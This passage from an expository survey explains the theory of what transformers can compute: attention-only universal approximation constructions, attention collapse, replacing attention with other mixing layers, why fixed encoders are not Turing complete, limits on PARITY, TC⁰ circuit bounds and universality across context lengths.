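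The cosine score for pair detection is a sum of two such terms, so a tiny head can compute it exactly. A score that uses a narrow peak to single out nearly equal tokens needs more terms as the peak narrows. For an arbitrary continuous target, the representation also allows the averaged vector to have $2dn + 1$ entries, which is more than the input has. A small head is therefore enough only if the target also has a representation with a short averaged vector.

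## Whether the two layers really need separate jobs

In most of the constructions so far, attention gathers information from the tokens and feed-forward layers compute the output from it. One can test this division of labour by removing the feed-forward layers or by replacing attention with something simpler.

A transformer without feed-forward layers has no ReLU, but softmax can still make it nonlinear if there is more than one score to weight. With a single token and nothing added to the input, softmax gives the only score a weight of 1, so every attention layer is linear and no stack of them can approximate $x^2$. Constructions without feed-forward layers therefore add constants for the tokens to attend to.

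### Choosing the nearest anchor

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, proved that two attention layers with linear maps attached can approximate every continuous function between sequences of a fixed length. Their building block is the truncated linear function, which computes $s = w^\top x + t$ from a token $x$ and cuts the result off at two limits $a$ and $b$:

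$$\mathrm{Range}_{[a,b]}(s) = \min(\max(s, a), b).$$

With $a = 0$ and a large enough $b$, this is ReLU on any bounded set of inputs.

The layer stores $p$ evenly spaced anchors, $L_k = a + k(b-a)/p$ for $k = 0, \dots, p-1$. The token supplies the query, and anchor $k$ supplies a key that gives it the score

$$\lambda k\,(2s - L_0 - L_k) = \frac{\lambda p}{b-a}\left[(s - L_0)^2 - (s - L_k)^2\right].$$

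The term $(s-L_0)^2$ is the same for every anchor, so the anchor nearest to $s$ has the highest score. That anchor's value is $L_k$, so a sharp softmax returns almost exactly $L_k$.

With $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $p = 5$, the anchors are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The table lists their scores before multiplication by $\lambda$ and the output for $\lambda = 100$.

| $s$ | Scores of the five anchors | Output | Exact value |
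|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0, −2.2, −4.8, −7.8, −11.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.47 | 0, 0.74, 1.08, 1.02, 0.56 | 0.4005 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0, 5.8, 11.2, 16.2, 20.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The truncation needs no extra step, because any number beyond the limits is nearest to the first or last anchor. Apart from a small softmax error, the output is within $(b-a)/p$ (here 0.2) of the exact value. A softer softmax can be more accurate between anchors. With $\lambda = 10$, the weights spread over the neighbours of 0.4, and the output for $s = 0.47$ is 0.466.

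Several heads can split the anchors. If each of $H$ heads holds $n-2$ of them, the bound becomes $(b-a)/((n-2)H)$. On the unit interval, with 102 tokens and ten heads, this is 0.001.

The linear map before the single-head layer copies each token into its own column, without mixing tokens, and adds rows and columns of constants. The keys and values contain only constants, so a token's output does not depend on any other token, and attention here does the job of a feed-forward layer.

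### From one token to the whole input

To approximate a function of all the tokens, Hu and colleagues place a grid over the possible inputs and, for each grid point, count roughly how many input entries lie close to the corresponding entries of that point. For two one-number tokens and the grid points $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the input $(0.9, 0.1)$ gets the counts 1, 0, 2 and 1. The first attention layer computes each entry's contribution from truncated linear functions. The second puts almost all its weight on the grid point with the highest count, $(1,0)$, and returns the target function's value there.

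Linear maps that act across the sequence let the counts add up contributions from different tokens. This partly reverses the division of labour, since linear maps help to gather the information and attention does all the nonlinear computation. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* also gives a version in which a bare softmax replaces the second attention layer.

The enormous table of the original proof remains. The first layer has $d$ heads for every grid point, so with ten grid values per entry, $d = 4$ and $n = 10$, it has $4 \times 10^{40}$ heads.

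Hu and colleagues also trained small attention-only models. On truncated linear targets, the error fell roughly in proportion to $1/p$ and $1/H$, as the theorem predicts. Attention maps showed tokens selecting individual anchors, but the researchers had written the anchors into the keys for that test, so the maps do not show that training would find the mechanism unaided. In a separate test, two-layer models trained from random weights learned to imitate a small ReLU network that mixed all the tokens. Their error also fell with more anchors and heads, which shows that such models can learn some functions of the whole input without feed-forward layers.

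### A single head after a map that mixes everything

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation*, reduced the attention part to one layer with one head. The linear map before it has the form

$$\mathrm{Linear}(Z) = \sum_i P_i Z Q_i + R.$$

Multiplying by $P_i$ on the left changes each token separately, while multiplying by $Q_i$ on the right combines tokens. The construction uses this freedom to write the input as one long vector $\tilde z$ of $dn$ numbers and compute its dot product with every grid centre $v_j$. Every token has therefore contributed to these dot products before attention begins.

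Attention then only has to find the nearest centre. Up to a scaling factor, centre $j$ has the score

$$v_j^\top \tilde z - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_j\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\tilde z\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\tilde z - v_j\rVert^2.$$

Each score is an affine function of the input, and the largest of several affine functions is called a max-affine function. For the input $(0.9, 0.2)$ and the same four grid points as before, the scores are 0, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, so the centre $(1,0)$ scores highest.

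A single head has one set of values for all positions, but the outputs at different positions must differ. Liu and colleagues solve this by encoding the target in the attention weights. Suppose the target's value at the chosen centre is $f$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The centre has two keys, with values 1 and −1, and the construction adds $\ln(1+f)$ to the first key's score and $\ln(1-f)$ to the second's. Softmax gives them weights of $(1+f)/2$ and $(1-f)/2$, so the output is $f$. For $f = 0.5$, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The query at each position selects the logarithms for that position's output.

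This theorem bounds the worst-case error, unlike the original. Near the border between two cells, softmax averages the target's values at neighbouring centres, and all of these values are close to the correct output.

The construction again needs a table of every cell. For $d = 4$, $n = 10$ and ten centres per entry, the linear map produces a matrix with $8 \times 10^{40}$ columns. The table can be smaller if the inputs occupy only a small part of the space. If the target changes by at most $L$ times the change in the input, and $N_x$ balls of radius $\varepsilon/(3L)$ cover all the inputs, then on the order of $dnN_x$ parameters suffice.

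### Translating ReLU networks into attention

If the attached linear map can mix tokens without limit, attention no longer has to gather information from different tokens. *Transformer Approximations from ReLUs* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows only a fixed preprocessing step that does not combine tokens. This step appends a token of zeros and gives each position its own one-hot code, a vector with a single 1. Three attention layers then imitate one layer of a ReLU network that takes the whole sequence as input.

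The first attention layer multiplies the entries of each token by weights that depend on its position. The second adds the results across positions. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so the layer cannot produce a sum such as $x_1 + 2x_2$ directly. Instead, it gives the two tokens scores of $\ln 1$ and $\ln 2$ and the zero token a score of $\ln 6$. The weights are then $1/9$, $2/9$ and $6/9$, and multiplying the values by 9 gives this sum. Negative coefficients require a second head.

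The third layer replaces ReLU with

$$s\cdot\frac{n e^{\lambda s}}{n e^{\lambda s} + 1},$$

which is what attention returns when it divides its weight between $s$ and 0 in the ratio $ne^{\lambda s}$ to 1. For $n = 3$ and $\lambda = 20$, the inputs 0.5 and −0.5 give 0.49999 and −0.00007. The approximation is worst near zero, where 0.05 gives 0.045 and −0.05 gives −0.026.

Attention therefore does both jobs. A ReLU network with $K$ layers translates into $3K$ attention layers, and for a fixed input size the number of heads grows in proportion to the network's width. This is useful because efficient ReLU networks are known for many specific functions. For example, the translated network can multiply all the entries of a fixed-size input to within an error of $\varepsilon$ using a constant number of heads and on the order of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ layers.

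For general targets, the bound on the number of heads grows as fast as with feed-forward layers. If the target has only one bounded derivative, the bound grows like $\varepsilon^{-dn}$, up to logarithmic factors.

The scores may also have to be extremely large. The bound on $\lambda$ contains the factor $K^2 W^{K+1} B^K/\varepsilon$, where $W$ is the width of the ReLU network and $B$ bounds its weights. For ten layers of width 100 and $B = 1$, this factor is $10^{24}/\varepsilon$. Smaller values may suffice, but the theorem does not guarantee that they do.

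### One head for every hidden unit

The results above build a network for a chosen target function. A 2023 construction instead converts the feed-forward layers of an existing transformer into attention, with almost no change to what the network computes. This conversion works directly for the activation function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

The conversion adds one bias token to the sequence and uses one head per hidden unit. If a token's entry for that unit is $x$, the head gives the token itself a score of $2\Omega - x$ and the bias token a score of $2\Omega$. The constant $\Omega$ is so large that all other tokens receive practically no weight. The token's own weight is therefore $1 - \sigma(x)$. With a value of $-x$ for the token and 0 for the bias token, the head returns $-x(1-\sigma(x))$, and the skip connection adds $x$:

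$$x - x(1-\sigma(x)) = x\sigma(x).$$

For $x = 2$, the token's own weight is 0.119, the head returns −0.238 and the result is 1.762, which is SiLU of 2.

Two more attention layers apply the feed-forward layer's weight matrices. In these layers, each token attends only to itself, so the value matrix can apply any linear map to the token's vector. The new heads, added position codes and bias token do not mix information across tokens, so the original attention heads still do all the mixing.

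GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads per layer, and the construction would need about 3,000 for the activation function alone. The largest GPT-3 model would need 49,152 per layer in addition to its existing 96. The construction also ignores layer normalization. It shows that feed-forward layers are dispensable in principle, but they remain a far more efficient way to apply a nonlinear function to each token.

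The constructions differ mainly in what their linear maps do before or between the attention layers.

| Construction | Linear maps outside attention | Do these maps mix tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| One truncated linear layer (Hu and colleagues, 2025) | Add constant rows and columns | No |
| Two attention layers (Hu and colleagues, 2025) | Act across the sequence | Yes |
| Single head (Liu and colleagues) | Compare the whole input with every grid centre | Yes, all of them |
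| Translation of ReLU networks (2026) | Add a zero token and position codes | No |
| One head per hidden unit (2023) | Add a bias token and position codes | No |

### Why deep attention can still collapse

These theorems seem to conflict with *Attention Is Not All You Need* (2021), in which Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas studied stacks of attention layers without skip connections or feed-forward layers. They proved that all tokens approach the same vector as depth grows, if the weights satisfy a bound and the tokens start close enough together. The convergence is doubly exponential, meaning the exponent grows exponentially with the number of layers.

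For example, let the two tokens be 1 and −1, with all weights equal to 1 and no skip connection. One layer turns the tokens $a$ and $-a$ into $a\tanh(a^2)$ and its negative. Successive layers give $\pm 0.76$, $\pm 0.40$, $\pm 0.063$, $\pm 0.00025$ and $\pm 0.000000000015$. Once $a$ is small, each layer roughly cubes it, so the number of leading zeros about triples.

The collapse depends on the weights and on the missing skip connection. If the value weight is 2 instead of 1, the tokens move apart, to $\pm 1.52$ and then $\pm 2.99$. With the original weights and a skip connection, they move to $\pm 1.76$ and then $\pm 3.52$.

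The collapse theorem describes what happens as depth increases with limits on the weights, whereas universality theorems allow networks of any depth with any weights. The constructions with one or two attention layers are far from the infinite-depth limit. The translation of ReLU networks can be deep and has no skip connections, but its position codes and very large scores let a head copy each token almost exactly instead of blending it with the others. The 2023 conversion keeps the skip connections.

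Dong and colleagues' result shows that many ordinary weight settings erase the differences between tokens, which makes skip connections important in practice. It does not show that attention needs feed-forward layers for expressivity.

### Replacing attention

The opposite test keeps the feed-forward layers and replaces attention with another way to gather information across tokens. Yun and colleagues argued that any component that computes contextual mappings could replace attention without loss of universality. *A unified framework for establishing the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* later turned this idea into a theorem, with token distinguishability as the main condition.

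Yun and colleagues tried two layers in BERT that take less computation than self-attention. The bilinear projection computes $X + W_O X W_P$, so it mixes tokens with the same matrix $W_P$ for every input. The separable convolution also uses fixed weights, combining each token with its neighbours through a separate filter for each coordinate. As a baseline, they tested attention that always takes the plain average.

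They trained each model to predict masked words and then fine-tuned it on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Layer that mixes tokens | Parameters (millions) | Masked-word accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 88.3 | 28% | 66% |
| Bilinear projection | 90 | 59% | 72.3% |
| Separable convolution | 102.5 | 60% | 73% |
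| Self-attention | 110 | 63% | 78.2% |

Self-attention did best, but its model was also the largest, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of input-dependent weights.

Universality does not explain the ranking either. Sumformer shows that a plain average is enough if the feed-forward layers are large enough, yet it did worst. On a finite set of inputs, almost every choice of $W_O$ and $W_P$ makes the bilinear layer give all tokens of all nonzero inputs different vectors, by the same volume-zero argument that Cheng and colleagues use for attention. Yun and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about the bilinear layer in this setting when they wrote that the bilinear and convolutional layers do not implement contextual mappings. The bilinear layer can pass on the necessary information, even though the trained model scored six points lower on MNLI.

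In a second experiment, Yun and colleagues replaced only the attention layers closest to the input with convolutions. Replacing one or two layers improved performance, but replacing more reduced it. They suggest that early attention layers tend to attend broadly to the whole sequence, which a convolution with filters of length 128 can do more efficiently. They infer from the drop in performance that attention does more than compute contextual mappings.

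Lee-Thorp and colleagues went further than these 2019 experiments in *FNet* (2021), replacing every self-attention layer in BERT with a Fourier transform, which mixes tokens without any trained weights. The models kept 92% to 97% of BERT's accuracy on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI.

Giving the two layers separate jobs, as Yun and colleagues' proof does, is one way to build a universal approximator. In other constructions, attention computes while a linear map gathers information from different tokens, or attention does both. None of these proofs establishes how a trained transformer divides these jobs between its layers, and the replacement experiments measure accuracy, which doesn't reveal what each layer computes.

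## Why universal approximation falls short of Turing completeness

In most of the theorems so far, the network is chosen after the number of tokens is fixed. A computer program has to handle inputs of every length with the same finite code, and it may run for as long as it needs. Turing completeness is the standard test for this kind of power. Yun and colleagues distinguish it from universal approximation and state that neither implies the other.

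### Turing machines

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet, and a head that reads one cell at a time. At every step the machine is in one of finitely many states. A finite table of rules determines what to write, which way to move and which state comes next, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. The machine stops when it reaches a halting rule.

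The machine below checks whether a string of bits has an even number of ones. It starts at the leftmost bit, in the state Even.

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 0 | right | Even |
| Even | 1 | 1 | right | Odd |
| Odd | 0 | 0 | right | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | 1 | right | Even |
| Even | blank | Y | none | halt |
| Odd | blank | N | none | halt |

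On the input 1011, the machine enters Odd, stays in Odd, switches to Even and returns to Odd, so it writes N. The same six rules work for inputs of any length. This machine only moves right, but others move back and forth and use the tape as memory. A machine can also run forever. If this one moved right and stayed in Even whenever it read a blank cell in that state, it would never halt on a string with an even number of ones.

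A system is Turing complete if it can carry out every computation that a Turing machine can, which includes everything that ordinary programming languages can compute. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) defines this formally for networks that read a string and then produce output vectors one after another. Such a network accepts a string if it eventually produces a vector from a chosen set of final vectors, with no limit on how many outputs this takes. The set of strings that a network accepts is its language, and a class of networks is Turing complete if its languages are exactly those that Turing machines accept.

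A Turing machine must also be able, in linear time, to compute the vectors for the input symbols and to recognise a final vector, so that neither step can perform the hard part of a computation. All weights must be rational numbers, because the infinitely many digits of a real number could in principle store the answers to infinitely many questions.

### Two different properties

| | Universal approximation (Yun and colleagues) | Turing completeness |
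|---|---|---|
| Task | A continuous function on $d$-by-$n$ matrices | A language that some Turing machine accepts |
| Input length | One fixed $n$ | Every length |
| Choice of network | After the target, $n$ and the tolerance | After the task, but before the input and its length |
| Number of steps | Fixed by the depth | Unlimited, possibly infinite |
| Result | Small average error | Correct for every string |

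A Turing-complete class of networks need not be a universal approximator. If we give each network in such a class a last step that outputs 1 for a final vector and 0 for anything else, the networks still accept the same languages, so the class is still Turing complete. But each network's output is now always 0 or 1, so its error on the constant target 1/2 is 1/2 at every input.

This failure comes from the form of the output, not from a lack of computing power. A Turing machine that reads and writes decimal digits can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, if we choose the machine after the target function and the tolerance. It can do this by storing the same table of small cubes that Yun and colleagues use in their proof.

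### Why a fixed encoder cannot run arbitrary programs

The other direction fails because an encoder with fixed weights always finishes, after a number of steps we can calculate in advance from the length of the input alone. With the dimensions of the smaller BERT (12 layers with 12 heads of size 64), computing the attention scores takes about 2.4 billion multiplications for 512 tokens and 9.7 billion for 1,024, whatever the tokens are.

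A small Turing machine can run for a very long time before it halts. One machine with five states and two symbols halts after 47,176,870 steps on a blank tape. A known machine with six states halts after a number of steps that has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. No computable formula based on a machine's size gives an upper limit for all machines that halt. If one did, we could solve the halting problem by running any machine up to the limit, because a machine that had not halted by then never would.

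Turing proved that no program solves the halting problem. Suppose a program $H$ could take the text of any program $P$ and correctly report whether $P$ halts when given its own text. We could then write a program $D$ that runs $H$ on its input, loops forever if $H$ returns yes, and stops if $H$ returns no. When given its own text, $D$ halts exactly when $H$ reports that it does not, which is a contradiction. The problem is undecidable even for machines that start on a blank tape, as Lance Fortnow notes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity.

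A Turing machine can accept the language of all programs that halt on their own text. It simulates the program and accepts if the simulation ends. If the program runs forever, the machine never gives an answer, which the definition allows. A fixed encoder with finite precision gives an answer for every string after a known amount of work, so if it accepted this language, it would solve the halting problem. Therefore, no class of such encoders is Turing complete, however deep the encoders are.

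Fixed encoders also fail on some problems that Turing machines can decide. One is whether a given program halts within $t$ steps, where the input contains $t as a decimal number. A 30-character input can specify a limit of more than $10^{20}$ steps. The time hierarchy theorem implies that every algorithm for this problem needs exponential time on some inputs. If the number of bits per value grows at most polynomially with the input length $n$, an encoder's total computation is also polynomial in $n$, so no fixed encoder can solve the problem at all lengths.

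### A separate network for every length

Universal approximation allows a different network for each input length. There are $2^n$ programs of $n$ bits, and each either halts or doesn't. For $n = 20$, the answers form a table of 1,048,576 bits. As with PARITY at a fixed length, the worst-case theorems and Kajitsuka and Sato's storage results imply that some transformer reproduces this table. The same argument works for every $n$, so for each length some transformer solves the halting problem for programs of that length.

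No single algorithm can produce these networks for every program length. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by building the network for any given program's length and running it on that program. For any single length, there is an algorithm that prints the right network, because the network can be written into the algorithm's text, but we have no general way to find out which network is right.

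The obstacle is computability rather than the size of the table. If we knew how many of the 1,048,576 programs halt, we could run them all in parallel until that many had stopped, and the rest would run forever. This 21-bit number therefore determines the whole table, but no algorithm computes it for every $n$.

An even simpler family has the same property. We can number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and define the correct output for every input of length $n$ to be 1 if program $n$ halts and 0 if it does not. The target for each length is then a constant function, which a tiny network can compute. The networks can all have the same size and differ only in a single bias, set to 0 or 1. But again no algorithm can produce the whole family, because choosing the correct bias for every $n$ would solve the halting problem.

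So a fixed encoder accepts too few languages to be Turing complete, and a non-uniform family, which can have an arbitrary network for each length, accepts too many. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) observe in their survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that a positional encoding that depends on $n$ introduces a mild form of non-uniformity. If uncomputable encodings were allowed, one could even contain the answer to a different instance of the halting problem for each length.

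Strobl and colleagues defend studying unlimited input lengths, even though real inputs always have some maximum length. They argue that a fixed maximum makes every language finite, which merges many kinds of language into one and hides the differences between easy and hard tasks. They add that the maximum keeps growing in practice, and that some theoretical limits seem to matter even for short strings. The size of the table supports their view, since a table for all strings of 1,000 bits has about $10^{301}$ entries, while the parity machine above needs six rules.

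### Counting without positions

Tasks much simpler than the halting problem also show what a single network can and cannot do on inputs of all lengths. Without positional encodings, softmax attention depends only on the proportions of the symbols in a string, because repeating the whole input leaves every weighted average unchanged. Pérez and colleagues use this to prove that such a transformer cannot recognise the strings with an even number of *a*'s. The string *ab* contains one *a* and *aabb* contains two, but the network gives both the same answer because half the symbols in each are *a*. The theorem covers a complete transformer with a decoder, and it holds for any number of output steps because the averaging removes the information about the count.

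This problem does not arise at a fixed length. If the network only has to handle strings of four symbols, a proportion of one half always means two *a*'s, and a lookup table can map each proportion to the correct answer. But no single network of this kind can handle strings of both length two and length four.

Pérez and colleagues also prove that a transformer without positional encodings can recognise the strings with more *a*'s than *b*'s. If *a* has the value 1 and *b* the value −1, a head with equal weights returns a positive average exactly when the *a*'s outnumber the *b*'s. For *aab* the average is 1/3. A machine with finitely many states and no tape can't do this at every length, because the difference it has to store can be arbitrarily large. Such a machine can, however, track parity with two states, as in the table of rules above, which a transformer without positional encodings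 can't do.

### The vanishing influence of one token

Positional encodings remove this obstruction, but parity remains difficult. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) proves that, even with positional encodings, no fixed encoder recognises PARITY at all input lengths if each head always attends to exactly one token. In a long enough input, one can fix a small share of the bits so that every head attends to them, and most of the other bits then have no effect on the output. Flipping one of these bits changes the parity, so the encoder must be wrong either before or after the flip.

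For softmax attention, Hahn bounded how strongly one token can affect the rest of the network. Suppose all attention scores lie between −1 and 1. The largest possible weight on a single token is then

$$\frac{e}{e + (n-1)e^{-1}} = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + n - 1},$$

which is 0.0073 for 1,000 tokens and 0.00007 for 100,000. If the values lie between 0 and 1, changing one token among 1,000 moves the average at any other position by at most 0.0073. The following layers can enlarge this change only by a constant factor, provided that no layer is arbitrarily steep. After a fixed number of layers, the influence of one token on the output at another position is still of order $1/n$.

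Flipping one bit always reverses the correct answer to PARITY, but for long inputs it barely changes the network's output. The network therefore cannot give the correct answer with high probability for all long strings, and its predictions must approach chance as inputs get longer.

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a fixed encoder that correctly classifies every binary string by whether its number of ones is even, if an answer counts as correct whenever the probability is on the right side of 1/2, however slightly. The positional encoding gives token $i$ the number $i/n$, where $n$ is the string's length, and a sign that alternates between even and odd positions. An attention head with equal weights computes the share of ones, $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of ones, and a feed-forward layer compares this share with $i/n$ at each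 position. The two are equal only at position $k$, where the sign shows whether $k$ is even.

For example, the string 10110 has three ones, so the share of ones is 3/5 and the match is at position 3, which has the sign for odd. A start token at position 0 handles strings with no ones. Two more heads then collect the result, one scoring even positions higher and the other scoring odd positions higher.

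The answer is correct, but only by a very small margin. The feed-forward layer can only produce a peak of height about $1/n$ at the matching position, and averaging over all tokens shrinks it by another factor of about $n$. With 100 bits and scores of 1 and −1, the difference between the two heads is about 0.00015. If the output layer applies the logistic function to this number, the correct answer gets a probability of 0.50004. Larger weights help at any given length, but the difference shrinks again as the string gets longer.

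Layer normalization can prevent this fading. It divides a vector by its standard deviation, which can turn a tiny difference into a large one. Hahn's bound then does not apply, because there is no limit on how much the operation can enlarge a difference. But Strobl and colleagues point out that all implementations they know of add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance before dividing, which restores the limit. With a common value of $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, one normalization layer can enlarge a difference by a factor of at most about 316, before any learned rescaling.

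Chiang and Cholak also suggest multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$, which breaks the assumption of bounded scores. If one token's score becomes $2\ln n$ and the others stay at 0, that token receives a weight of $n^2/(n^2+n-1)$, which is 0.999 for 1,000 tokens and approaches 1 as the input grows. So Hahn's theorem limits confidence under particular assumptions, but it does not show that softmax encoders cannot represent PARITY. However, according to Strobl and colleagues, transformers in experiments failed to learn PARITY even for strings of 2 to 50 bits.

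### Threshold circuits and the class TC⁰

A more general limit comes from circuit complexity, which measures how many gates and how many layers a circuit needs to solve a problem. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a constant number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially in the input length $n$. These circuits use NOT gates, along with AND, OR and threshold gates that can take any number of inputs. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a given number of its inputs are 1.

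PARITY belongs to TC⁰. For three bits, let $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$ be gates that check whether at least one, two or three of the bits are 1. The number of ones is odd exactly when at least two of $T_1$, $\neg T_2$ and $T_3$ are true. For the input 101, only $T_1$ is true, so the number of ones is even. For $n$ bits, the same method needs $n$ threshold gates, some NOT gates and one final threshold gate, and the depth stays the same. Researchers proved in the 1980s that constant-depth circuits without threshold gates need exponentially many gates to compute PARITY.

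The parity machine takes $n$ sequential steps, while the circuit takes a constant number of parallel steps. A task that looks sequential may therefore have a fast parallel solution, so an encoder's fixed depth does not by itself show that it cannot perform the task.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC⁰ contains every language that a fixed encoder recognises if it computes with numbers of on the order of $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the input length. The proof translates the encoder into a circuit. An attention head multiplies numbers, takes exponentials, adds up $n$ terms and divides, and threshold circuits of constant depth can do each of these with numbers of this size. They can also compute the feed-forward layers. Because the encoder has a fixed number of layers, the whole circuit has constant depth.

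Using $\log n$ bits is a compromise between fixed and unlimited precision. With a fixed number of bits, a head cannot spread its attention equally over a very long input, because weights of $1/n$ eventually round to zero. In 16-bit half precision, this happens beyond about 34 million tokens. With unlimited precision, a single number can encode the entire input, and the translation into small circuits no longer works. Precision proportional to $\log n$ is just enough to store a position or a count.

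Merrill and Sabharwal's circuits are also uniform, meaning that one algorithm with very little memory can produce the circuit for any input length. Without this condition, TC⁰ would include functions that encode the halting problem by giving the same output for all inputs of a given length, since each length would need only a trivial circuit.

### What is proved about problems outside TC⁰

We would learn the most from placing encoders in TC⁰ if we knew which everyday problems lie outside it. The natural candidates come from NC¹, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when every gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows like $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of input bits. For a million bits, $\log_2 n$ is about 20. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and every uniform NC¹ problem is in P, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.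 *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026) studies TC⁰ and NC¹ in terms of formal proof systems.

Following a ball under one of five cups through $n$ swaps and evaluating a logical formula with nested brackets are among the hardest problems in NC¹. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no fixed encoder with $\log n$ bits of precision can solve either problem at all input lengths. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the same is true of computing the output of an arbitrary circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, which is among the hardest problems in P.

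AI systems proved many open conjectures in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not these. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (November 2026) still describes superpolynomial lower bounds for depth-two TC⁰ circuits as a major open problem. Proving that some problem in NC¹ or P has no small threshold circuits of any constant depth would settle that question, since depth two is a special case.

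Separating the uniform classes could be easier, but there is no sign of such a proof either. Fortnow (2026) lists 40 groups of theoretical computer science results in *OpenAI Math Collection*, and none of the titles mentions a separation. The list does include a proof that randomness adds nothing to computation with logarithmic memory, but that proof shows that certain classes are equal.

In late November, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to his post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Even a proof that P differs from NP would not show that TC⁰ differs from P. The limits on tracking cups and evaluating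 formulas therefore still depend on unproven conjectures, but the result that fixed encoders are not Turing complete does not.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, and with it the strong version, by finding a faster algorithm for certain logic problems. The proof in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*, by Haverbeck and colleagues, assumes the strong version, so it no longer rules out a fast algorithm that approximates attention well on all inputs. Zaheer and colleagues' limit on sparse attention rests on a conjecture about finding orthogonal vectors, whose main support was that it followed from the strong version. As Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem is unaffected because it does not depend on either hypothesis.

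### One network for all lengths

A transformer with fixed weights can still be a universal approximator across lengths if the targets for different lengths are consistent with each other. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré work out the exact condition in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*. They treat a sequence of $n$ tokens as measurements of a continuous curve over the time interval from 0 to 1, with token $i$ taken at time $i/n$, so the measurements in a longer sequence are closer together over the same interval.

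The tokens must therefore change gradually. For all positions $i$ and $j$, their difference may be at most

$$\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert \le \omega\!\left(\frac{|i-j|}{n}\right),$$

where $\omega$ is a fixed continuous function with $\omega(0) = 0$ that never decreases and is concave. For example, if $\omega(r) = 2r$, neighbouring tokens can differ by 0.2 in a sequence of ten and by 0.002 in a sequence of 1,000.

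The target is a family of continuous functions, one for each length $n$, whose output at position $i$ depends only on the first $i$ tokens. The family has a continuous limit if its outputs approach those of a single continuous map from curves to curves as $n$ grows, at the same rate for all allowed inputs. For example, the sum of the tokens so far, divided by $n$, has a continuous limit because it approaches the integral of the curve. If token $j$ has the value $j/n$, the integral is 0.5, and the final output is 0.55 for 10 tokens, 0.505 for 100 and 0.5005 for 1,000.

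The theorem states that for every such family and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is one causal transformer whose error is below $\varepsilon$ at every position of every allowed input, whatever its length. Unlike the original theorem of Yun and colleagues, this one bounds the worst-case error. One attention layer with heads of size 1 and one feed-forward network are enough. The number of heads and hidden units may depend on the target and on $\varepsilon$, but not on $n$.

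Each token vector also contains its position $i/n$. This does not directly reveal the length, since the middle of every sequence has the position 1/2. A head with equal weights supplies the missing information. It averages the positions up to $i$, and

$$2\cdot\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\frac{j}{n} - \frac{i}{n} = \frac{i+1}{n} - \frac{i}{n} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

The proof describes the first $i$ tokens by the distribution of their values and positions, which contains everything the target may use. Each head measures this distribution in one direction. If the tokens have the values $y_j$ in that direction and the scores are $ty_j$, the head returns

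$$\frac{\sum_j y_j e^{ty_j}}{\sum_j e^{ty_j}} = \frac{d}{dt}\log\sum_j e^{ty_j}.$$

Together, these averages for all $t$ and all directions determine the distribution, so any two different distributions give different outputs for some head. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem then implies that a polynomial in the outputs of finitely many heads approximates the target, and the feed-forward network approximates this polynomial. A single choice of heads works for every length because the inputs of all lengths, together with their limiting curves, form a compact set.

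Furuya and colleagues also prove the converse. If transformers with this positional information and any finite depth can approximate a family this well at all lengths, the family must have a continuous limit. The target that outputs 1 at odd positions and 0 at even ones shows why. In a long sequence of identical tokens, a fixed network receives almost the same information at positions $i$ and $i+1$, except near the start, so it produces almost the same output at both. The targets differ by 1, so the error at one of the two positions must be at least about 1/2.

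For an input of all ones, this alternating target is the running parity. PARITY therefore has no continuous limit and fails the condition. This result does not apply to Chiang and Cholak's network because its positional encoding contains an alternating sign and its outputs only have to be on the correct side of 1/2.

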